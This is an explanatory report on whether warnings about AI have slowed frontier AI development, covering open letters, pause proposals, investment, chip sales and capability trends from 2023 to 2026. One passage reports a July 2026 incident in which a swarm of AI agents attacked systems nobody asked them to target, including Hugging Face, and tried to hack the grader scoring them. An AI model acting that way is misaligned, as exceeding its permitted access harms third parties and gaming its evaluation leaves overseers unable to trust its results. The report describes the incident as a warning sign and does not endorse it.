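# Do warning signs from AI capabilities change the pace of AI development?

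## What counts as a warning sign, and what would slowing down mean?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since about 2023, those models have improved fast enough to alarm many people, including some of the companies' own staff, who have signed public warnings. Testers have found models able to do dangerous things, and in July 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, broke into another company's computers. Evidence like this could make companies, investors and governments more careful. It could also make them hurry, because a dangerous capability is often a valuable one too, and no competitor wants to be the one that stops. Even people who share the same concerns about AI disagree about which effect is stronger.

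The question is difficult partly because "warning" covers several kinds of event and "slowing down" can refer to several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

### The companies and how they train a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Because what counts as most capable keeps changing, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines frontier AI by what systems can do rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

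Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Developers track it with pretraining loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

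Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can be very capable but badly aligned, and many of the warnings concern that combination.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats it as a spectrum. At the mild end, models write code for filtering training data, which they have done for years. At the other end, each model would build its successor without any human taking part in the process or understanding it. No AI system can do that yet, though Amodei thinks one may soon.

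A race is a situation in which each developer or state gains by being first and fears being second.

### Four kinds of warning sign

A warning sign is any evidence, public or internal to a company, that AI is becoming more capable or more dangerous than people had assumed.

The mildest kind of warning sign is a capability breakthrough, a demonstration that AI can do something it could not do before. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the standard example. It harmed nobody, but it was a wake-up call because it caught people off guard, according to *The AI Safety community*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

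A safety warning is a statement by experts, staff or a company that the technology is dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The credibility of such a statement depends on who signs it, and these signers work for the companies they would like to see slowed.

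An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real harm. If a coding agent wipes a customer's database, that is an incident, and it would still be one if an engineer stopped the agent just before the deletion. Official definitions tend to be narrower. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential dangers. The World Internet Conference likewise requires consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A study of warning signs has to include near misses, since people can learn as much from them as from accidents.

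A warning shot is a serious but survivable incident that could change how people act. The July 2026 break-in is the obvious candidate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe, and he gives the incident as one of two reasons to advance capabilities more slowly. Someone who thinks the danger is small would describe the same event as a bug that engineers found and fixed. The definition includes "could" because if only events that changed behaviour counted, warning shots would work by definition, and there would be no point investigating whether they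 do.

One event can be several of these at once. For example, a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* reports that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents discovering and exploiting flaws in real programs. A developer can sell that ability to banks and software firms, which want to find their own flaws before criminals do. Criminals would pay for it too. An investor would see these results as a capability breakthrough, while the developer's own staff would see them as grounds for a safety warning. If an agent uses the ability on a system it was never meant to touch, that is also an incident. An investor and a regulator can therefore want opposite responses to the same report.

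### Five things called pace

Strictly speaking, the pace of AI development is how fast the most capable models improve. People also use "pace" to mean money invested, computing power used, the start dates of training runs, or release dates, all of which are easier to observe.

Spending is the easiest measure to see, but it mainly reflects expectations, because much of the money goes to chips, data centres and salaries long before any model appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that investment commitments suggest the major developers expect further gains, but that unforeseen technical limits could still slow progress.

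Computing power is more closely tied to the models themselves, but it is still a misleading measure. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Many took far fewer, and outsiders had often assumed more. A company also divides its computers between training, research and other work, so its total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three measurements, including the allocation of computing power and the share of AI research that AI itself performs.

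When a company announces a pause, it delays the start of a training run. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The model itself may be delayed by less, because researchers can use the wait to find better ways to train. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, modelled a six-week pretraining delay during which other research continued. He estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

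The improvement of the best models is what bears on danger, but it has no agreed unit. Pretraining loss is one candidate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to figures that OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. But pretraining loss doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

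The public notices release dates, but these can lag far behind the rest of AI development. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dating from August, September and November 2026, the last of which is well ahead of the company's strongest public model. Withholding a model keeps outsiders from misusing it, but does not by itself stop the company's own researchers from using it. If they use it to help develop its successor, the frontier can speed up while customers see nothing new.

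Amodei has proposed a waiting period aimed at that gap, during which a company would not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days for legislation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own first step, an experimental 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is no longer than this because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Even so, a two-week wait before research use seems to delay superintelligence more than a six-week wait before pretraining. The comparison is a little unfair because the waiting period applies to every new model, while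 the pretraining delay happens once. Both estimates also come from versions of the same AI Futures Project model.

A slowdown may also let unused progress build up, which forecasters call an overhang. If developers agreed not to push pretraining loss below some limit, they could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and a company that later broke the limit, or outlasted it, could quickly make up much of the lost ground. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises this problem but still supports such a limit, arguing that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first.

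People who want AI development to slow down disagree about how much. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of work, for a set time or until a condition is met. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours pacing and considers a stop infeasible and undesirable. Häggström, who favours stopping, had compared the proposal in Amodei's first essay to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85.

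### The counterfactual problem

To claim that a warning slowed development, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the warning, which nobody can observe. Suppose a developer plans to double its spending on training next year, but an incident frightens the board and it approves only a 60 percent increase. The warning slowed the growth in spending, but someone looking only at the totals would see spending rise and might conclude that the warning had no effect.

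It is just as easy to mistake an ordinary gap between pretraining runs for a slowdown. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about the Anthropic delay, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now move on to later training stages, as part of its normal cycle. A pause with a stated cause is better evidence of a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Still, a chief executive may have reasons to present ordinary scheduling as caution.

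Warnings and investment can also rise together without either affecting the other, because rapid improvement in models gives people more reason both to worry and to invest. Plans that a company wrote down before the warning are some help in separating these explanations, because they show what it would otherwise have done. Decisions that cost the company money or reduce its lead are also some help.

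### Three developers and a pause

To see what a pause can do, suppose developers A, B and C are all working towards the same dangerous ability. A would reach it on 1 January, B on 1 March and C on 1 September. The dates are invented, but the gaps are realistic enough. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The example assumes for now that a pause stops all progress at the company that pauses and changes nothing anywhere else.

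| Who pauses | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | First arrival moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | 1 March | 1 September | – |
| A, for six weeks | 12 February | 1 March | 1 September | six weeks |
| A, for six months | 1 July | 1 March | 1 September | two months |
| A and B, for six months | 1 July | 1 September | 1 September | six months |
| A and B, for a year | 1 January, a year late | 1 March, a year late | 1 September | eight months |

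If only the leader pauses, the first arrival is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. The six-week pause is shorter than A's two-month lead, so it delays the first arrival by the full six weeks and A stays ahead by 17 days. With the six-month pause, B gets there first on 1 March. The last four months of A's pause add no further delay, and they leave A four months behind a rival that may be less careful. A report on pause mechanisms that Fudan University summarises also concludes that a pause by one laboratory accomplishes much less than a synchronised one, because competitors advance in the meantime.

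The assumptions were generous, and relaxing them moves the dates in both directions. If A stops only pretraining and continues its other research, its arrival slips by less than six weeks. Lifland estimates a slip of two or three days, which would put A's arrival at 3 or 4 January. An overhang would let A make up some of the lost time afterwards. B may also see an opportunity and speed up. If B arrives on 1 February, A's six-week pause will have delayed the first arrival by one month.

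On the other hand, B's progress may depend on A's. Developers borrow each other's ideas, and they can train a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If A's pause leaves B with less to copy, B's date moves back too, and the six-month pause gains more than two months. B may also pause because it is alarmed by the same thing that alarmed A, a possibility researchers study using formal models of racing.

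## Did AI development slow as the warnings mounted from 2023 to 2026?

In March 2023, thousands of people asked AI companies to pause. Outsiders can find no overall slowdown in the models, chip sales and company accounts from the more than three years since, and by most measures development sped up. The exception is the first year, when the best public models hardly improved, for reasons that take some care to work out.

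### Three public warnings

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

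Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the open letter in the first days, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. The total eventually reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or take existing products off the market.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of leading researchers signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the companies best placed to cause the danger. The statement contained no deadline and no request to stop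 anything, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all economically relevant work. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories include Wozniak and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, which organised this statement too, counts 134,015 signatures, four times as many as for the six-month pause it had requested two and a half years earlier.

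### The six months in the letter

The pause would have run until at least 22 September 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows a rough comparison of the models released during those six months. GPT-4 scored 126, and four models released in that period scored lower: Anthropic's Claude 2 (120), Google's PaLM 2 (115 for its largest version), Meta's Llama 2 (114) and Falcon-180B (112), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The first model on Epoch's list to score higher than GPT-4 was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

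The signatories had asked for a pause in training, which comes months before release, so that list can't show whether the companies paused. Google said in May 2023 that it was training a new model called Gemini. When it announced Gemini that December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. So at least one developer was training a stronger system in the middle of the six months.

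OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and OpenAI kept building on top of GPT-4. For a while, the leading developer did roughly what the signatories wanted, but apparently for its own reasons. No frontier developer announced a pause in response to the letter.

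Some signatories went on to build the kind of AI they had warned about. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six months were over. By July 2025, its model Grok 4 scored 147, less than a point behind the best model then available. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement did not visibly slow down either. Every model that Epoch AI marks as state of the art, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, came from one of their three companies.

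Some of this may be hypocrisy, but a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still prefer racing to being the only one who stops. The letter asked all key developers to pause at once, and nobody ever offered that. The signatures are therefore decent evidence of what the signers believed, but they don't show much about what the signers would do alone.

### Money and computing power

Chip sales are the clearest measure of investment, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use. In May 2023, two months after the letter, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $7.2 billion. In November 2023 it reported $18.1 billion, so its revenue more than doubled over roughly the period in which the signatories wanted a pause. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion, about sixteen times the May 2023 figure and double the figure from a year earlier.

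The large technology companies' capital spending (on buildings and equipment) rose a little later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Its spending was nearly flat in 2023, the year of the letter, but that is probably a coincidence, because Nvidia's customers were buying more chips at the time.

The developers' own spending is growing faster still. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for running AI agents, as opposed to training models, grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's estimate. A good part of the investment therefore goes to serving customers with existing models.

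The 2025 statement did not interrupt investment either. At around the same time, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that a country which stopped alone would give China an enormous advantage. The announcement illustrates how little a statement by outsiders affects spending that is already under way. It is not evidence that the statement provoked anyone, because a company does not draw up a plan of that size in reply to an open letter.

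### The best models improved faster

On the index, the frontier advanced by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and has advanced by about 14 points a year since. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Date | Public warning | Best score so far on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
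| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | 126 (GPT-4) |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | 126 (GPT-4) |
| October 2025 | Statement asking for a ban on superintelligence | 150 (GPT-5 Pro) |
| July 2026 | Letter from 1,386 employees of frontier companies | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |

Because a single index might mislead, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. Companies adopted those models because they worked better, so the timing of the acceleration has no obvious connection to any warning.

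Anthropic seems to have sped up again later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the company's progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI tools doing research work probably drove much of the gain, but it found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

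*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a more modest explanation. It points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but that neither company's has doubled twice. Anthropic may simply have got its gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This matters for forecasting because a one-off gain need not repeat, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep doing so. On either explanation, Anthropic sped up while warnings were becoming more frequent.

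### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining from finished products. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of the company's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. The warnings do appear to have changed the company's behaviour in this case, but only in how much it disclosed.

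The numbers mean something fairly concrete. A model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over the whole text. In symbols, for N tokens,

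loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token. At a loss of about 0.76 (47 percent), a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50 percent).

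OpenAI has been taking these seemingly small steps much faster. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years. Cotra and Denain of METR calculated that progress since February 2026 has been seven times the earlier rate, at which the same change would take five to six months.

The figure of seven depends on how one draws the line through 13 points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. It also reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break in 2026. One possible reason, METR's researchers hypothesize, is that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, a skill that a company can improve while pretraining loss barely moves.

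The data are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it admits that its sample is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Mowshowitz also notices from the curve that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who measured the pace of development by loss alone would conclude that OpenAI nearly stopped soon after the 2023 letter and started again in 2026.

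Caution doesn't seem to have been the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures fit that account. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measure loss on different text, so the levels are not directly comparable. If gw is right, the sevenfold figure exaggerates the underlying acceleration, because the years before it were unusually slow.

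OpenAI's models kept improving throughout this period. They gained 27 points on Epoch's index from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, mostly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

### Better algorithms for the same money

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed the recent gains to rapid progress in training methods, which he said let most of the Claude models released that year use modest computing power. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports the same point from his colleague Sam McCandlish, that more efficient methods can bring a model to a higher level with the same computing power or less.

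Spending can understate the pace of AI development when training methods improve. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on training in 2027 as in 2026, but its researchers find methods that need only a third of the computing power for the same result. The developer can now train a model that would have cost three times as much a year earlier, even though its budget hasn't grown. For the same reason, a limit on the computing power used in training allows more capable models every year unless someone keeps lowering it.

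Spending can also overstate the pace of AI development when a company buys chips to serve customers rather than to train models. The investment figures above are therefore good evidence that the warnings did not deter companies and investors, but only indirect evidence of how fast models improved.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas and find better algorithms. Cutting a developer's total supply of chips would presumably slow its progress on algorithms too, after some delay. Capping only the size of its largest training run would have much less effect. Kaplan works at Anthropic, which competes on efficiency and has reason to advertise it, although the redactions in METR's assessment suggest that the company does regard its methods as valuable secrets.

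Pretraining loss would not fill the gap, because it misses whatever a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan's example is Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the capabilities index. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this more generally by estimating how fast the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rise when pretraining loss stays the same. They rise about 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models as a group, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov does not take for granted, progress would continue at about half its current rate even if pretraining loss stopped improving.

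### How large a slowdown could go unnoticed?

Nothing in the aggregate data looks like a response to a warning. Investment rose, and capabilities improved faster than before. OpenAI's pretraining loss was the only measure that stalled, apparently for technical reasons. This is fairly strong evidence that public statements alone had not caused a large, lasting slowdown by mid-2026.

It is much weaker evidence against a small slowdown. Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, so a six-week halt by every developer would leave it about 1.6 points lower. That is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score: Epoch's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, about three points either way. Even the six-month pause that the signatories wanted in 2023 would have been hard to see. At the slower rate of that time, it would have left the index about three points lower, and the range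 for GPT-4 ran from 121 to 130. A trend through many models is more precise than any one score, but it takes a year or more of releases to establish. By then, models may well also be getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says.

How much companies would have spent without the warnings is also unknown. Alphabet might have spent $100 billion in 2025 instead of $91 billion. It is equally possible that the warnings drew attention to how powerful AI was about to become and attracted money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

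It is also too early to conclude much about the effect of the 2026 warnings. Models released that autumn were mostly in development before the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's delayed pretraining run will not start until January 2027. If the summer's events slowed frontier development, the effect would appear in models that nobody outside the companies has seen yet.

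## Why do capability breakthroughs draw in money and rivals?

Investment kept growing through the warnings of 2023 to 2026. One likely reason is that a capability breakthrough, even one that alarms safety researchers, usually shows investors that the technology works and competitors that they have fallen behind. But those who invested after a breakthrough had often already planned to, and some of the best-known stories about breakthroughs setting off investment look weaker once one checks the dates.

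### Proof that something works

Suppose a laboratory needs $1 billion to attempt a new kind of AI product, which would earn $10 billion if it worked. An investor who gives it a 5 percent chance expects to get back $500 million and refuses. Then a rival releases a product of the same kind, and the investor raises the estimate to 30 percent. Even if competition has halved the possible earnings to $5 billion, the expected return is now $1.5 billion, so the project is worth funding.

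The usual real-world example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The title of a New York Times article reprinted by Jordan News conveys the alarm at Google: *The new chatbot is a ‘code red’ for Google’s search business*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

Google knew that chatbots were possible before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in 2017, and in 2021 the company had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA. It held LaMDA back from general release, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. ChatGPT's success weakened Google's main commercial reason for caution by showing that the public wanted a chatbot despite such faults and that another company would supply one.

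Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is weaker evidence that breakthroughs draw in money than its timing suggests, because talks were reportedly under way before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft (2023) announced the "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment, which the press put at $10 billion, on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after the release. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared in October 2022, and Fortune reported that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal.

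According to GeekWire's report on evidence from a 2026 trial, Microsoft was already preparing in April 2022 to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. That month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.) ChatGPT, which launched that November, therefore can't have prompted the deal, though it may have affected the terms. Microsoft had been an investor since 2019 and probably didn't need a public launch to judge OpenAI's research progress.

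A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, revealed in the same trial, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, the investment would break even on average at a 14 percent chance of success. A company facing payoffs like these can have serious doubts and still invest, so a safety warning would have to lower its estimated chance of success a great deal to change the decision.

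### A rival's success as a threat

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. People often present the plan as a result of AlphaGo's win. The investor Kai-Fu Lee makes a strong version of this claim in his book *AI Superpowers*. He writes that the plan came less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the plan by supplying 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017.

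| Date | AlphaGo | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | "Internet Plus" initiative, later linked to AI |
| March 2016 | Beats Lee Sedol | |
| April 2016 | | Five-year plan for the robotics industry |
| July 2016 | | 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | | Experts meet to plan an AI strategy to 2030 |
| February 2017 | | AI becomes the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | Beats Ke Jie | |
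| July 2017 | | State Council's AI plan |

The match against Ke Jie cannot have started the planning. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting on 1 September 2016, eight months before the match, at which the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed a long-term AI strategy that the science ministry had commissioned. The 2017 funding also cannot all have been a response to the plan, which appeared in the second half of that year.

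The match against Lee Sedol may still be an example of a breakthrough that drew in money and rivals. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calls it one turning point in China's view of AI. It cites two professors who had advised on China's AI plan and called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Quartz attributes the same account to two professors whom the New York Times did not name, so this widely repeated claim may rest largely on one newspaper interview. The Chinese government also left AI off the list of scientific megaprojects it published four months after the match, which casts some doubt on the claim.

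Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate motive. He reports that more Chinese AI companies were founded between 2014 and 2016 than in all previous years combined. AI was already a priority before AlphaGo, which probably made it a higher one.

South Korea provides better evidence of motive than the two anonymous advisers do, because its president explained her own decision. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* reports that President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for the country's AI industry within days of Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo. She said South Korea was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had presumably prepared some of the programme already, since a few days is too short to design one that large, and AlphaGo gave them the occasion to announce it.

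### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests and that anyone could download. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, far less than people thought American developers were spending. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors had concluded that developers would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer.

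That conclusion depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal, because it became worth using steam for more things. The standard measure is the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant and the price p changes, total spending changes in proportion to

p^(1−ε)

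Suppose the price of using AI falls by 90 percent. If ε is 0.8, use grows about sixfold and total spending falls by 37 percent. If ε is 1.2, use grows about sixteenfold and total spending rises by 58 percent. The investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that total spending would fall.

The large technology companies still planned to spend heavily after DeepSeek's release and the fall in Nvidia's shares. In early February 2025 Alphabet announced that it would spend about $75 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. Meta kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion, and Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion. But Meta and Microsoft had made their plans before Nvidia's shares fell, and Alphabet and Amazon must have prepared most of theirs before then too. The announcements are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek did not cause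 a cut in spending, but only weak evidence that it caused an increase.

Data on AI use fit the Jevons story but don't prove it. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 models. The share of text processed for agents rose from almost nothing in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026, while the price per unit of that text fell. But agents also became much more capable over those two years, so people would have used them more even if the price had stayed the same.

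Cheaper training affects the pace of development more directly, because developers can train a better model on the same budget. DeepSeek had published many of its methods, and American developers could adopt them. They also faced a new rival, although according to an essay in American Affairs, a policy journal, people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances. Competitors can respond to an exaggerated breakthrough as strongly as to a real one, at least until they learn that it was exaggerated.

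### Companies founded out of alarm

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Seven months later they and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that its bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

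OpenAI's founders meant it to be a safeguard against Google, but staying at the frontier turned out to be expensive, and OpenAI came to need products and investors of its own. Musk offered to lead it, was turned down, and left its board in 2018, according to Fortune. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Other people then came to distrust OpenAI and likewise founded rival labs. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety at the centre of their work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, so some of the capital, as well as the founders, came from people worried about AI. Musk, disgusted with OpenAI's direction, launched xAI and said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. In 2024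 OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence.

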